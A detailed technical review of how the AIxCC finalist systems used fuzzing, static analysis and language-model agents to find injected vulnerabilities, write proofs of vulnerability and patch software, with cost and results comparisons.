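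Kim and colleagues tested Bullseye on 11 targets from the preparation rounds, with five nine-hour runs per target. It found the crash sooner than AFL++ on seven targets and later on the other four, taking more than twice as long on two of those. On one target in the image library libtiff, Bullseye found the crash in four of five runs, while AFL++ failed in all five.

The final provides weaker support for directed fuzzing. Only Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug used it, and Zhang and colleagues report that neither found a vulnerability in a delta scan that all the teams without it had missed. They attribute the finalists' success on delta scans mainly to language models, which could read the change and write an input for it directly. Directed fuzzing may still have saved time.

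### Java and the last mile

A C program with a memory error, run under a sanitizer, often crashes as soon as an input reaches the faulty line. Many Java vulnerabilities instead arise where the program passes an attacker's data to a sensitive call, or sink, such as one that opens a file or starts another program. A harmless argument to that call causes no trouble, so Jazzer, the Java fuzzer in OSS-Fuzz, monitors such calls and reports a finding only if the argument shows that an attacker could control it. The fuzzer therefore has to reach the sink and supply the right argument.

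Atlantis-Java separated these two jobs. It listed the sinks in the project and removed those whose arguments an attacker couldn't influence, such as a command with fixed text. In 95% of cases on the team's benchmark, this cut a list of hundreds or thousands of sinks to fewer than 100. A directed version of Jazzer targeted up to 15 sinks at a time and spent twice as much time on those connected with a code change or a SARIF report. The system saved every input that reached a sink so that other tools could turn it into a PoV.

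How much this second job matters is clear from an experiment with 42 Java vulnerabilities, in which each harness received eight hours on more than 100 processor cores:

| Result of fuzzing | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Never reached the sink | 11 |
| Reached the sink but didn't trigger the vulnerability | 16 |
| Triggered the vulnerability | 15 |

Kim and colleagues call the 16 cases in the middle group the "last mile." In nine of them, the argument had to meet complicated conditions, such as forming a particular XML document. Atlantis's ExpKit tool gave a language model the saved input, the source code along its route and a description of the sink, and the model wrote new inputs. ExpKit triggered 13 of the 16, six of them with a single query. The team designed it after studying these 16 failures, so it may do worse on others.

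When execution reached a sink, the concolic engine could also add the condition that Jazzer detects and solve for an input that meets it. For memory exhaustion, it used the solver to find the largest array that the program's own checks would allow.

Team Atlanta and Shellphish also changed Jazzer's sanitizers to better guide the fuzzer towards a valid PoV. Zhang and colleagues say Shellphish loosened its version. Presumably, a looser check reacts to an argument that is nearly right, and the fuzzer can then improve it.

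### Which parts of Atlantis produced the crashes

The final's logs link 118 verified PoVs to the parts of Atlantis that produced them. Many of these PoVs concern the same vulnerability, and the logs are incomplete because the servers were unstable.

| Source of the crashing input | Language model used during the final | Verified PoVs |
|---|---|---|
| Multilang: seeds supplied with the projects | No | 9 |
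| Multilang: ordinary fuzzer | No | 58 |
| Multilang: concolic execution | No | 2 |
| Multilang: dictionaries | A little | 0 |
| Multilang: Testlang | Moderately | 8 |
| Multilang: agents that search the code for bugs | Heavily | 7 |
| Atlantis-C | For seeds and changes to inputs | 18 |
| Atlantis-Java | In several components | 15 |
| Unknown | – | 1 |

The ordinary fuzzer produced about half the total. Nine PoVs didn't need fuzzing, because a seed supplied with the project already crashed the modified software. Kim and colleagues conclude that good seeds and dependable fuzzing should come before language models. The organizers had planted many flaws that were easy to hit.

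But the table probably understates what the models contributed, because it counts each crash only for the part that produced the final input. If a model's script creates a ticket with a valid checksum and the fuzzer then lengthens the name, the crash is counted for the fuzzer. For the same reason, the zero for dictionaries doesn't prove that they were useless. Kim and colleagues say that every part helped to extend coverage in the rehearsals and their own tests, but the table can't confirm this. That would take repeated runs with one part switched off each time.

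### Shallow timeouts and poor Java seeds

Nearly all of this machinery failed on one harness for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. The harness could reach six injected vulnerabilities, four that made the program run too long and two that exhausted its memory. Zhang and colleagues found that an easily triggered timeout could prevent the fuzzer from reaching the others. Once the fuzzer has found that timeout, many of its new inputs trigger it again. On a harness that normally manages 1,000 runs a second, one 25-second run takes as long as 25,000 normal ones.

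A person would fix the first timeout, at least temporarily, and continue fuzzing the repaired program. The finalists' systems could write patches, but no team had its system work this way. Timeouts leave nearly identical traces, so the systems tended to mistake different ones for the same bug. The PDFBox projects also included their own copy of Jazzer, which replaced the version a system had installed, along with any improvements to it.

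Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the final's projects and found three-quarters of the injected C vulnerabilities but only about a sixth of the Java ones. They attribute the gap to the lower quality of OSS-Fuzz's default Java seeds, stricter input formats, and the many Java flaws that involve timeouts or memory exhaustion. They did not repeat the experiment with better seeds, so it is unclear how much these would narrow the gap.

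## Language models that search for bugs directly

Fuzzing starts from inputs and waits for a crash. A security researcher often works in the opposite direction, reading the code until something looks wrong and then building an input to prove it. Five finalists had agents do this. On the ticket library from the earlier example, the work has four steps:

1. List suspicious places. A model or a static analyser flags the step that copies the passenger's name, along with many harmless places.
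2. Filter the list, because investigating every entry would cost too much.
3. Confirm that an input can reach the place, by tracing the calls from the harness to the copying step.
4. Produce an input that demonstrates the fault. An agent writes a script that builds a ticket, and ordinary software runs the harness on it.

A crash under the sanitizer proves that a suspected fault is real, but if one input doesn't cause a crash, another still might. The systems therefore needed limits on how long to keep trying.

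Not every system followed all four steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, Buttercup made no list, and its agent looked for the flaw while writing the PoV. Lacrosse stopped after filtering and wrote patches for the remaining candidates without a PoV. BugBuster took none of the four steps. Theori (2025) wrote on the day of the award ceremony that no other team had used models to write PoVs directly, but Zhang and colleagues later found agents for this in the code of four other teams.

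### Finding suspicious places

| System | Where candidates came from | How the system filtered them |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Models, CodeQL, lists of sinks | Agents chose; reachability check |
| RoboDuck | Models, Infer | A model's confidence score, then an agent |
| FuzzingBrain | Models | Models chose |
| Artiphishell | Models, CodeQL, Semgrep, an entropy measure | Weighted vote across sources |
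| Lacrosse | Models | Weighted vote across models |

CodeQL, Semgrep and Infer are existing static analysers. CodeQL turns a program into a database that a user can query, for example to find every path from a file's contents to a copy operation. Semgrep searches source code for patterns. Lists of sinks, the functions that are dangerous to call with untrusted input, are mainly useful for Java.

Infer follows values from function to function and reports any operation it can't prove safe. Theori chose Infer because it needs no new rules for each project. In Theori's set-up, about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms. Infer also missed some real flaws because of its own bugs, a few of which Theori fixed. It has to observe how the software is compiled. Theori's final system did not use Infer for Java.

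A model can look for flaws without such rules, but the system has to decide how much code to show it. RoboDuck showed the model either a single function with little context or several complete files that were likely to be related, and it used two different models for each method. Only the complete files could include the length check that makes copying the station name safe.

RoboDuck asked a language model for a single answer about each piece of code instead of running an agent on it, because the repositories were too big for an agent to examine every piece. Theori reports that these scans found several bugs that conventional tools had missed, though they also produced many false alarms.

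A delta scan is much easier because the code change narrows the search. RoboDuck gave the change to two agents in parallel, one of which received a version without the parts that seemed irrelevant to the compiled program. For each suspected flaw, the agent had to describe what an input would need to trigger it. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains that this requirement was mainly meant to make the model consider whether a harness could trigger the flaw. In the example Theori published, the agent found all three vulnerabilities in a change to Nginx and raised no false alarms. Theori doesn't give a success rate over many changes.

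### Ranking the candidates

RoboDuck's first filter asked a language model whether a report was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. To generate text, a model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. RoboDuck used the probabilities of the two answers to calculate a score between 0 and 1. It repeated the question several times because the probabilities varied slightly between runs.

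The score lets RoboDuck rank the reports, whereas a yes or no would only divide them into two groups. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability. Even if a model scores every report too high, RoboDuck examines the right ones first, as long as real flaws score higher than false alarms.

Scoring a report cost about $0.001. The second filter was an agent that could browse the source, which cost about $0.50 per report, so RoboDuck used it only on the top 20% or until it reached a spending limit. Suppose a project has 10,000 reports:

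| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Score all 10,000 | $10 |
| Agent examines all 10,000 | $5,000 |
| Score all, then the agent examines the top 2,000 | $1,010 |

Even the last option would cost slightly more than an equal share of the competition's model budget, about $940 per project, so the spending limit was necessary. If all 10,000 reports came from Infer, only about ten would be real. A perfect ranking would put all ten in the top fifth, but 1,990 false alarms would remain there, so the score could not replace the agent.

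Artiphishell and Lacrosse used weighted votes instead. Each source votes on whether a candidate is real, and the system adds up the weights of the sources that voted yes. Zhang and colleagues don't report the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. The ticket library now has a third candidate, a possible arithmetic error in its refund code. Each source's weight is in brackets, and the last column shows a score of the kind RoboDuck used, from a model that was given one function at a time.

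| Candidate | CodeQL (2) | Semgrep (1) | Model A (3) | Model B (2) | Vote, out of 8 | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's name: no length check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 6 | 0.95 |
| Station name: length checked elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 | 0.85 |
| Refund: amount may be too large | No | No | Yes | Yes | 5 | 0.80 |

If the system can investigate only two candidates, the vote selects the passenger's name and the refund, while the confidence score selects the passenger's name and the station name. Each method picks one poor candidate. The refund can't lead to a PoV because no harness calls that code, and an agent that browses the source would find the length check on the station name.

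With equal weights, the station name and the refund would tie at two votes each. Adding sources doesn't always help. CodeQL and Semgrep both flag the station name because both miss the same check, so the second vote adds almost no information. Several models may also make the same mistakes, especially if their training data overlap.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the filters separately, so it is unknown which dropped fewer real flaws. Dropped flaws matter more than false alarms. A false alarm wastes some money, but the system will probably find a dropped flaw only if the fuzzer does.

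### From a suspicion to a crash

A candidate is useful for a PoV only if a harness can reach it. FuzzingBrain's static analysis listed the functions that each harness could reach, typically reducing thousands to a manageable number. Models then ranked these functions by how likely they were to be vulnerable. Sheng and colleagues learned the importance of checking reachability in a rehearsal, when their system used up its OpenAI credit, much of it on harnesses that could not reach the vulnerable code.

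For C projects, the tool that worked out which functions call which often took more than an hour or ran out of memory. The team cut large programs down to a size the tool could handle and gave it ten minutes to finish. If it didn't, the agents received no reachability information.

Reaching the code isn't enough to prove a fault. In a record that Kim and colleagues reproduce, Atlantis's analysis marked one sink in Apache Tika as reachable from seven harnesses but exploitable from none. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell therefore divided the work between one agent that got the program to the suspicious code and another that triggered the fault there. In the ticket library, the first job is to get the opening letters and the checksum right, and the second is to choose a name that is too long. If an attempt fails, the system can identify which job needs more work.

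The agents revised their inputs after each failure, and the five systems differed in how much information they provided for this:

| Information | What an agent could learn about a rejected ticket | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | How the library reads a ticket | All five |
| Call paths | Which functions lead from the harness to the copying step | Atlantis, FuzzingBrain, Artiphishell |
| Coverage | That the program stopped in the checksum routine | Atlantis, RoboDuck, Artiphishell |
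| Logs | The library's error message | All except Buttercup |
| Debugger | The checksum that the library expected | Atlantis, RoboDuck, Artiphishell |

The table follows Zhang and colleagues, who recorded only features that were switched on in the submitted code. This may be why it differs from the account by Sheng and colleagues, who say that FuzzingBrain also used coverage and showed the model each executed branch with three lines of code on either side.

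All except RoboDuck also gave their agents advice on particular types of vulnerability. For instance, FuzzingBrain had prompts for 10 categories in C and 15 in Java.

Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes in detail one attempt, which involved an integer overflow in the remote-desktop software FreeRDP. An integer overflow occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. The maintainers had already fixed this bug in a later version. RoboDuck started with only a short warning from Infer. The agent found which harness could reach the code and built a first input, which the program rejected. The debugging agent then identified the check that the input had failed and explained what was missing from its format. After 40 minutes and about $4.25, the agent had a working PoV.

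Theori's fuzzing had never found this bug, despite many hours on many processor cores. RoboDuck flagged it in several test runs but rarely triggered it. The $4.25 covers only the successful attempt. In Theori's tests, the attempts on a whole project typically cost hundreds of dollars, partly because agents also pursued false alarms.

### Exchanging inputs with the fuzzers

An agent's failed input can still help a fuzzer. Suppose an agent builds a valid ticket with a 60-letter name, just short enough to fit. A fuzzer with a mutator that recomputes the checksum may need only a few changes to make the name too long. For this reason, all five systems with PoV-writing agents passed the agents' inputs to the fuzzers. Theori sometimes saw the fuzzer use an agent's failed input to crash the program before the agent did.

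FuzzingBrain stored such inputs in a folder that it shared with libFuzzer. Its agents produced so many that the system deleted every input older than ten minutes to keep the folder from growing without limit. This was simpler than checking which inputs reached new code, but it could delete good seeds.

ExpKit, Atlantis's tool for Java inputs that reach a sink without triggering the fault, also sent its attempts to a fuzzer. Here the fuzzer ignored coverage. The inputs had already reached the sink, so rewarding inputs that reached new code might have led the fuzzer away from it.

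In Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell, the agents also used results from the fuzzers. Coverage data showed them which code no input had reached. When a fuzzer reached a suspicious place without triggering the fault, the system could pass that input to the agent responsible for triggering it, so the agent didn't have to work out how to reach that code.

This can produce far more inputs than a model can examine. In Team Atlanta's experiment, fuzzing reached the sink but got no further for 16 flaws. Kim and colleagues attribute four of these failures to an excess of inputs that diverted the fuzzer's effort. ExpKit grouped the inputs by the sequence of function calls that led to the sink and always chose the group it had tried least often, so it tried a route with thousands of inputs no more often than a route with one.

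### How the teams organized their agents

In its comparison of the finalists, Trail of Bits groups RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain together as systems where models do most of the reasoning and conventional tools check the results or serve as a fallback. But the two teams organized their models very differently.

RoboDuck's main PoV agent called on other agents to answer questions about the source code, which it could not read directly, and to write an input encoder or debug a failed attempt. It received only their results, which kept the details of each search out of its limited context window.

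The input encoder was a Python function that turned meaningful values into the bytes a harness expected. An encoder for the ticket library might take a passenger's name and add the opening letters, length and checksum. RoboDuck tested the encoder separately and saved it for every later candidate on the same harness, so an agent working on another flaw in the ticket reader could concentrate on the flaw itself.

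A hypothetical example shows why such a division can help. If each step has a 2% chance of sending an agent irrecoverably in the wrong direction, a 40-step task succeeds about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). If the work is instead split into four ten-step tasks, and the system can check each result and retry a failed task once, each task succeeds about 97% of the time and all four succeed about 87% of the time. The gain comes from the retries, so it depends on having a reliable check for each task.

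Theori also restricted what the agents could do. The agent that answered questions about the source code had three tools, for looking up a definition, finding every mention of a name, and reading about 50 lines of a file. A general command line would have been more flexible, but searching the Linux source for a common word could return nine megabytes of text, far more than a model could take in. Choosing the tools took Theori longer than any other part of developing the agents.

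For each candidate, RoboDuck ran three PoV agents at once, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and stopped the others when one succeeded. If an agent kept failing, the system prompted it to suggest three explanations and test each with the debugger.

Agents can also hide faults in the rest of the system by working around them. In the FreeRDP attempt, the agent that answers questions about source code returned no answer several times. The main agent usually retried with a simpler question and still produced a PoV. Theori concludes that success alone doesn't show that every part is working.

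Ten of FuzzingBrain's 23 strategies produced PoVs, and each tried to do the whole job, with no comparable division of labour. Six were for full scans, two for delta scans, one for SARIF reports and one for projects without a harness.

The simplest strategy for a delta scan gave a model the code change, the harness and advice on the relevant language and sanitizer. The model wrote a script to generate an input, which the system then ran. If nothing crashed, the model received the output and tried again. Each model had up to five attempts before the system moved on to the next of five models. The advanced version requested five inputs per attempt, so it could test up to 125 within its 30-minute limit. It also showed the model the full source of the changed functions and could request inputs for up to 20 call paths.

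Because the many strategies ran independently, one could fail without stopping the rest. They could also repeat one another's work, since they shared little apart from the corpus. In a rehearsal, several strategies wrote to the same file, and the system sometimes submitted a different input from the one that had crashed the program. The team fixed this by giving each strategy its own files.

Sheng and colleagues report that the models found nearly all of FuzzingBrain's PoVs in the rehearsals, mostly within 30 minutes. LibFuzzer found only one or two. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, since the team used no other fuzzer and made little effort to improve libFuzzer. The team thinks it probably missed vulnerabilities by not adding other fuzzers.

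To save money in the final, FuzzingBrain switched off the sanitizer for undefined behaviour, which includes some arithmetic errors. In projects with more than ten harnesses, it also switched off the sanitizer that detects the use of uninitialized memory. It therefore could not reliably confirm flaws that only these sanitizers detect, even if a model had found them.

Buttercup used its models for narrower tasks. Trail of Bits describes it as a combination of static analysis and AI-guided fuzzing. Its PoV agent worked from source code and advice on types of vulnerability, without coverage data or a debugger. The team expected mid-priced models to be good enough for such tasks.

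Kim and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as Buttercup's models. In the final, Buttercup processed 12.8 billion input tokens, about three times as many as Atlantis, but its model bill was $21,100, compared with $29,400 for Atlantis. These totals cover patching as well as bug-finding. Atlantis's bill was higher partly because its models wrote more output, which providers charge for at a higher rate than input.

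## What the combined systems found that fuzzing alone did not

A finalist may have missed a vulnerability because its techniques were too weak or because it ran out of disk space before it started looking. The final's records often don't show which, partly because each team chose what to log. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, with no language model, on the injected vulnerabilities and compared the results with what the finalists had found.

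### Ordinary fuzzing as a yardstick

The experiment used the plain fuzzer from Atlantis-Multilang and the OSS-Fuzz settings from the final. Each harness ran for up to six hours on 16 processor cores that shared seeds. A run stopped early if it found every injected vulnerability in the harness. Zhang and colleagues did this three times and counted a vulnerability as solved if any run found it. The experiment used 8,906 CPU-hours in total.

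The experiment used very little compute by the competition's standards. Kim and colleagues planned for about 1,500 cores on each 12-hour full scan and 3,000 on each six-hour delta scan. Either scan comes to 18,000 core-hours for one project, about twice the total for the whole experiment. But the experiment had a big advantage because it ran only on harnesses that led to an injected vulnerability, while the finalists had 301 harnesses across the 24 repositories and didn't know which ones led to one.

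| Injected vulnerabilities | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by ordinary fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by finalist systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The "neither" row is calculated by subtraction. More than half of the injected vulnerabilities could be found without a language model, at least by someone who knew which harness to run.

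Kim and colleagues credit Team Atlanta with 43 vulnerabilities, 42-b3yond-6ug with 41, Theori with 34, three other teams with 28 each and Lacrosse with one. These numbers match each team's count of accurate proofs of vulnerability, so they may include some zero-days. Either way, a plain fuzzer in a laboratory found at least as many injected vulnerabilities as five of the seven finalists did in the final.

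### Why Java was so much harder

Ordinary fuzzing solved 75% of the C vulnerabilities and 17% of the Java ones. It did worse on Java because of the stricter input formats, poorer seeds and many timeouts described earlier, and because a fuzzer that reaches a sink must still supply the right argument there.

The choice of projects also explains part of the gap, because the C total includes the 21 mostly easy flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd. Even if fuzzing solved all 21, it must have solved nine of the other 19 C vulnerabilities, or 47%, which is still well above the Java figure.

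Of the 23 Java vulnerabilities, 21 were in three libraries that read complicated file formats: Commons Compress for archives, POI for Microsoft Office documents and PDFBox for PDF files. The low Java figure may therefore be due as much to these formats as to the language.

### The 22 extra vulnerabilities

Every finalist except Lacrosse found between seven and 16 vulnerabilities that the experiment had missed. Together, they found 22, so no single system found them all. Based on that range, an average of two to four systems found each vulnerability, so most were probably not lucky finds by a single system.

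Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems were especially good at using the hints in a code change. One example is a pair of vulnerabilities in curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. Curl calls the faulty code through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of the function to run. The call doesn't name the function, so a static analyser can easily miss the connection, but the systems still worked out how to reach the faulty code.

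The hints may have mattered less than this count suggests. Zhang and colleagues give examples of vulnerabilities that went undetected: two in curl delta scans and a group behind one PDFBox harness in a full scan. If all five unsolved Java vulnerabilities belong to that group, the finalists found 15 of the 17 vulnerabilities that fuzzing missed in delta scans and seven of the 12 it missed in full scans. Those seven would be all the full-scan vulnerabilities that fuzzing missed outside the PDFBox harness, and the finalists would have found them without hints.

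Structured input formats were another obstacle for fuzzing. *Arch Assembly Delta*, the AIxCC organizers' notes on one of the POI tasks, describes a flaw in new code for reading the properties of an XLSX spreadsheet. An attacker could use the flaw to make the program send requests to a server of the attacker's choice. An XLSX file is a ZIP archive of XML documents, and random changes easily break both formats. The organizers expected the flaw to be easy to find with static analysis but hard to find with fuzzing. The finalists' models could work out the format from the source code.

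In other cases, the program checked or transformed the input in a way that gave the fuzzer no useful feedback. Commons Compress had several "zip slip" vulnerabilities, in which a file in an archive has a name that makes the program write it outside the intended folder. AIxCC's *Forget Midnight* describes one where the program checks the name before replacing unusual Unicode characters with standard equivalents, a step called normalization, so a name can pass the check and then become dangerous. The organizers expected the repair to be simple but the PoV to be hard, because writing the PoV takes obscure knowledge of Unicode. Language models are trained on a lot of text about Unicode, while a fuzzer would have to hit on the right characters by chance.

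The organizers built these zip-slip flaws to be increasingly difficult. AIxCC's *Pedestrian Fisherman* ranks a version with symbolic links (files that point to other files) as the hardest, because a system has to reason about where each link leads. At least one finalist found this version, but fuzzing did not. AIxCC's *movie* appears to cover an easier version that used URL encoding, and it lists five teams with a scoring PoV.

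AIxCC's *plan* page appears to cover another Commons Compress vulnerability that fuzzing missed, this one behind an arithmetic check. Four teams scored a PoV for it. That page and the one for the URL-encoding task both list their tasks as part of the third rehearsal, although Zhang and colleagues say the rehearsals used separate challenges. If the pages are right, the teams may have had a chance to prepare for these two vulnerabilities.

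The Tika vulnerability required a different kind of reasoning. According to AIxCC's *Virtue Pot*, the organizers added an inefficient method for converting decimals to fractions, with no time limit. The vulnerability is not a memory error. To write a PoV, a system had to understand the method well enough to find an input that would make it extremely slow.

### How much credit the language models deserve

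Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the additional vulnerabilities found to language models. They point out that almost every team had built substantial model-based tools, while only a few had improved the fuzzers themselves. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain consisted mostly of basic parallel fuzzing and language models, yet each found at least seven vulnerabilities that the experiment had missed. Directed fuzzing also did not lead to any unique finds in delta scans.

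There was no ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time and measure how much worse it does. Zhang and colleagues say the best test would move all the teams' techniques to one platform with equal resources, but they considered it too expensive. In their comparison, a finalist differed from the plain fuzzer in its language models, but often also in its seeds, fuzzers, static analysis and computing power. They acknowledge that longer fuzzing, a different fuzzer or a team's private seeds might have found more of the vulnerabilities.

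Some of these alternatives are unlikely for particular systems. Buttercup and FuzzingBrain had no seeds from before the competition and added no fuzzers to the OSS-Fuzz defaults. Buttercup spent only $18,500 on computing in the whole final, less than any team except Lacrosse, so it probably didn't succeed through brute force. FuzzingBrain spent much more but put little effort into fuzzing. The day before the award ceremony, Trail of Bits estimated that direct reasoning by models produced about 90% of FuzzingBrain's PoVs. This is a rival's estimate, but it agrees with the FuzzingBrain team's own account of the rehearsals.

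BugBuster's results are harder to interpret. Besides model-written seeds, it used directed fuzzing and seeds collected before the competition. It found at least seven vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing had missed, and any of these could be responsible.

There is good evidence that language models were necessary for some of the 22 finds, but not enough to say how many. The comparison also doesn't show whether it was more useful to have an agent write the PoV or a model write seeds for a fuzzer.

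### What Atlantis's records add

The earlier table sorted Atlantis's 118 verified PoVs by the component that produced them, but counting PoVs gives too much weight to a few easy targets. The photo-metadata library libexif accounts for 25 of the 118, though it had only two injected vulnerabilities.

Counting harnesses largely avoids this problem. For each harness, Kim and colleagues list the parts of Atlantis that produced a verified PoV or a duplicate of one. Sorting the 48 harnesses that had at least one verified PoV gives:

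| Successful parts of Atlantis | C harnesses | Java harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Only conventional parts of Multilang (supplied seeds, ordinary fuzzer, concolic execution) | 25 | 2 |
| Only model-based parts of Multilang (Testlang, agents) | 3 | 1 |
| Only Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java, which combine both kinds | 2 | 7 |
| Parts from more than one of these groups | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 13 |

The conventional parts were enough on 71% of the C harnesses but only 15% of the Java ones. These shares are close to the 75% and 17% of vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing solved in the experiment. The two results are not fully independent, because the experiment used Atlantis's own fuzzer. Some crashes attributed to that fuzzer in the final's logs may also have depended on seeds from a model.

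In four cases, including a FreeRDP harness for security certificates and a curl harness for FTP, a file transfer protocol, only the model-based parts of Multilang succeeded. Atlantis-Java was the only successful part on seven of the 13 Java harnesses. The logs don't separate the results of its language models from those of its directed fuzzing and concolic execution, so they don't show how much the models contributed where ordinary fuzzing was weakest.

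Atlantis also had far more failed attempts in Java than in C. Of its 600 Java PoVs, 23 passed verification and 82 were duplicates. Of its 402 C PoVs, 94 passed and 69 were duplicates.

### What fuzzing found and the systems missed

By DARPA's count, the finalists together found 54 vulnerabilities. These include the 22 that fuzzing missed, so the finalists also found 32 of the 34 that fuzzing found. Individual systems found far fewer of those 34. Three systems found 28 vulnerabilities each, but fuzzing had missed at least seven of each system's 28, so each found at most 21 of the 34.

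System outages caused many of these misses, but others came from small errors in how the systems built the software or checked for crashes. For example, the video decoder dav1d had an integer overflow that could be detected with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer but not AddressSanitizer. Several teams included UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but only Buttercup handled this vulnerability correctly.

Systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux computers, had four vulnerabilities that AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai* calls "trivially fuzzable." The organizers thought every competitor could produce crashes for all four, yet only five teams scored a proof of vulnerability (PoV) on the project. One vulnerability crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organizers ran each PoV 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs only once, got no crash and discarded a valid PoV.

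Other systems had trouble before fuzzing started. The image library libavif used a testing framework that starts its own fuzzer, which broke some systems' set-up. Wireshark's 47 compiled harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, or almost a terabyte in total, and could fill a system's disks. In shadowsocks-libev, some systems did find crashes but then mistook separate vulnerabilities for duplicates, because the five vulnerabilities differed only in their line numbers.

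A programmer could fix any of these problems fairly quickly after noticing it, but nobody was allowed to intervene during the final, and each project could break a system in a new way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could perhaps handle such set-up problems themselves, though no team had tried this.

### What nothing found

On the PDFBox harness described earlier, the easily triggered timeout hid at least two of the other flaws. More computing time would not have helped much, because the fuzzer would have spent most of it on the same timeout.

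The two unsolved C vulnerabilities were both in curl. To reach one, an input needed several bit-level operations in the right order. The other required AES encryption, a standard way of scrambling data with a secret key, combined with Base64, which represents data as plain text. A Python script can do both easily, but the model that writes the script has to get every detail right. If it uses the wrong key or reverses two steps, curl can't use the result, and the failure may not show which step was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest using tools to check the intermediate steps.

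The faulty code was apparently not hard to recognize. In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, discussed the organizers' partial descriptions of all six vulnerabilities injected into curl. He judged the bugs fairly straightforward and suspected that many newer tools could find them. One copied a value from a web server's response into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, much like the ticket library. Stenberg was judging whether a tool could spot the flaws in the code, whereas the finalists also had to produce an input that got through the encryption.

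He thought the real obstacle was probably the number of other suspected flaws the tools reported, some of them wrongly. One commercial tool had recently given the curl project more than 600 possible issues to examine.

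## How the systems write and check patches

All seven finalists repaired vulnerabilities with roughly the same loop. Suppose a system has a PoV for the ticket library from the earlier example, a ticket whose 70-letter name overruns the 64-byte buffer. The system then:

1. works out the root cause from the sanitizer's report and the source code
2. has a model write a patch
3. builds the patched library
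4. runs the PoV again to check that it no longer causes a crash
5. runs the project's own tests
6. returns to the model with the error message if any check fails
7. discards patches that duplicate one it already has
8. submits the rest.

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the checks in steps 3 to 5. Enlarging the name buffer to 128 bytes would be a plausible patch here, but not a semantically correct one. BugBuster skipped the project's tests.

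A sanitizer reports where the program crashed, but the mistake may be somewhere else, so all seven systems let their agents search the source code. Zhang and colleagues found that Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also separated the search for the root cause from the writing of the patch. Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell examined several PoVs together, up to 15 in Buttercup. Crashing tickets with names of 65, 70 and 200 letters, for example, make it easier for a model to identify the length as the problem. Artiphishell also had a root-cause finder that didn't use a language model and ranked possible causes by a weighted vote of static-analysis reports, stack traces and other evidence.

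Java timeouts usually leave no stack trace, which is the list of functions that were running when the program failed. When a PoV caused a timeout, Atlantis ran it again and recorded the stack 30 times while the program was stuck. Functions that keep appearing in these records probably belong to the endless loop.

Fuzzing usually needs one build, but patching needs a new one for nearly every attempt. Atlantis and Artiphishell saved time by reusing the unchanged parts of earlier builds. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Atlantis's patching subsystem, reports that this cut build time by an average of 55% on 107 C projects from OSS-Fuzz. Zhang and colleagues describe a Wireshark case in which the build still used up most of the 30 minutes Atlantis allowed per vulnerability.

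### Dividing the work between agents

Buttercup used a chain of four agents. The first identified the root cause, the second chose a strategy for the fix and the third wrote the patch. The fourth examined failures at each step and advised the others on what to change. For example, if a patch for the ticket library didn't compile because it used an undefined constant, the fourth agent could point this out without restarting the analysis.

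RoboDuck's patcher ran in a loop and, like its main PoV agent, put its questions about the source code to a second agent.

BugBuster ran a single agent design with 16 combinations of settings. The settings included the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the information in the prompt, such as stack traces and earlier failed patches. Failed patches can keep a model from repeating a mistake, but they may also lead it to reuse a bad idea, so it makes sense to try prompts with and without them. The final results don't show how well this worked, because BugBuster lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software.

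Lacrosse started with cheap models and moved to more expensive ones when the cheap ones failed. Suppose a cheap attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 60% of the time, while an expensive one costs $1. Trying the cheap model first then costs $0.50 on average ($0.10 + 0.4 × $1), half as much as always using the expensive one. But the system switches models only when a check fails, so if the cheap model merely enlarges the buffer and the patch passes, the system doesn't try the better model.

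FuzzingBrain's 13 repair strategies differed in how much code and what advice they gave the model. Artiphishell used an agent that could explore the code freely, along with a simpler method in which program analysis selected the relevant code and a model wrote a small patch in one attempt. Artiphishell kept the patches from both methods and chose between them later.

### Eight agents in Atlantis

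Team Atlanta built six patching agents and added two existing open-source ones, Aider and SWE-agent. The last column of the table, taken from the Atlantis report by Kim and colleagues, shows how many vulnerabilities each agent attempted in the final and for how many of those it produced a plausible patch.

| Agent | Main idea | Plausible patches |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | One agent alternates between fetching code and testing patches, with up to ten tests | 29 of 36 |
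| Prism | Separate teams of agents analyse, patch and evaluate, so that no single one has to hold all the information | 29 of 39 |
| Vincent | The model first lists rules that the program must follow | 27 of 37 |
| Martian | One agent finds the faulty function and another edits only that function | 20 of 41 |
| ClaudeLike | Modelled on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code; hands searches to a helper that can't change files | 0 of 4 |
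| Aider | Makes small, direct edits | 1 of 8 |
| SWE-agent | Runs commands and revises its patch according to the results | 0 of 4 |
| Eraser | Uses Team Atlanta's own trained model to choose code | Not listed |

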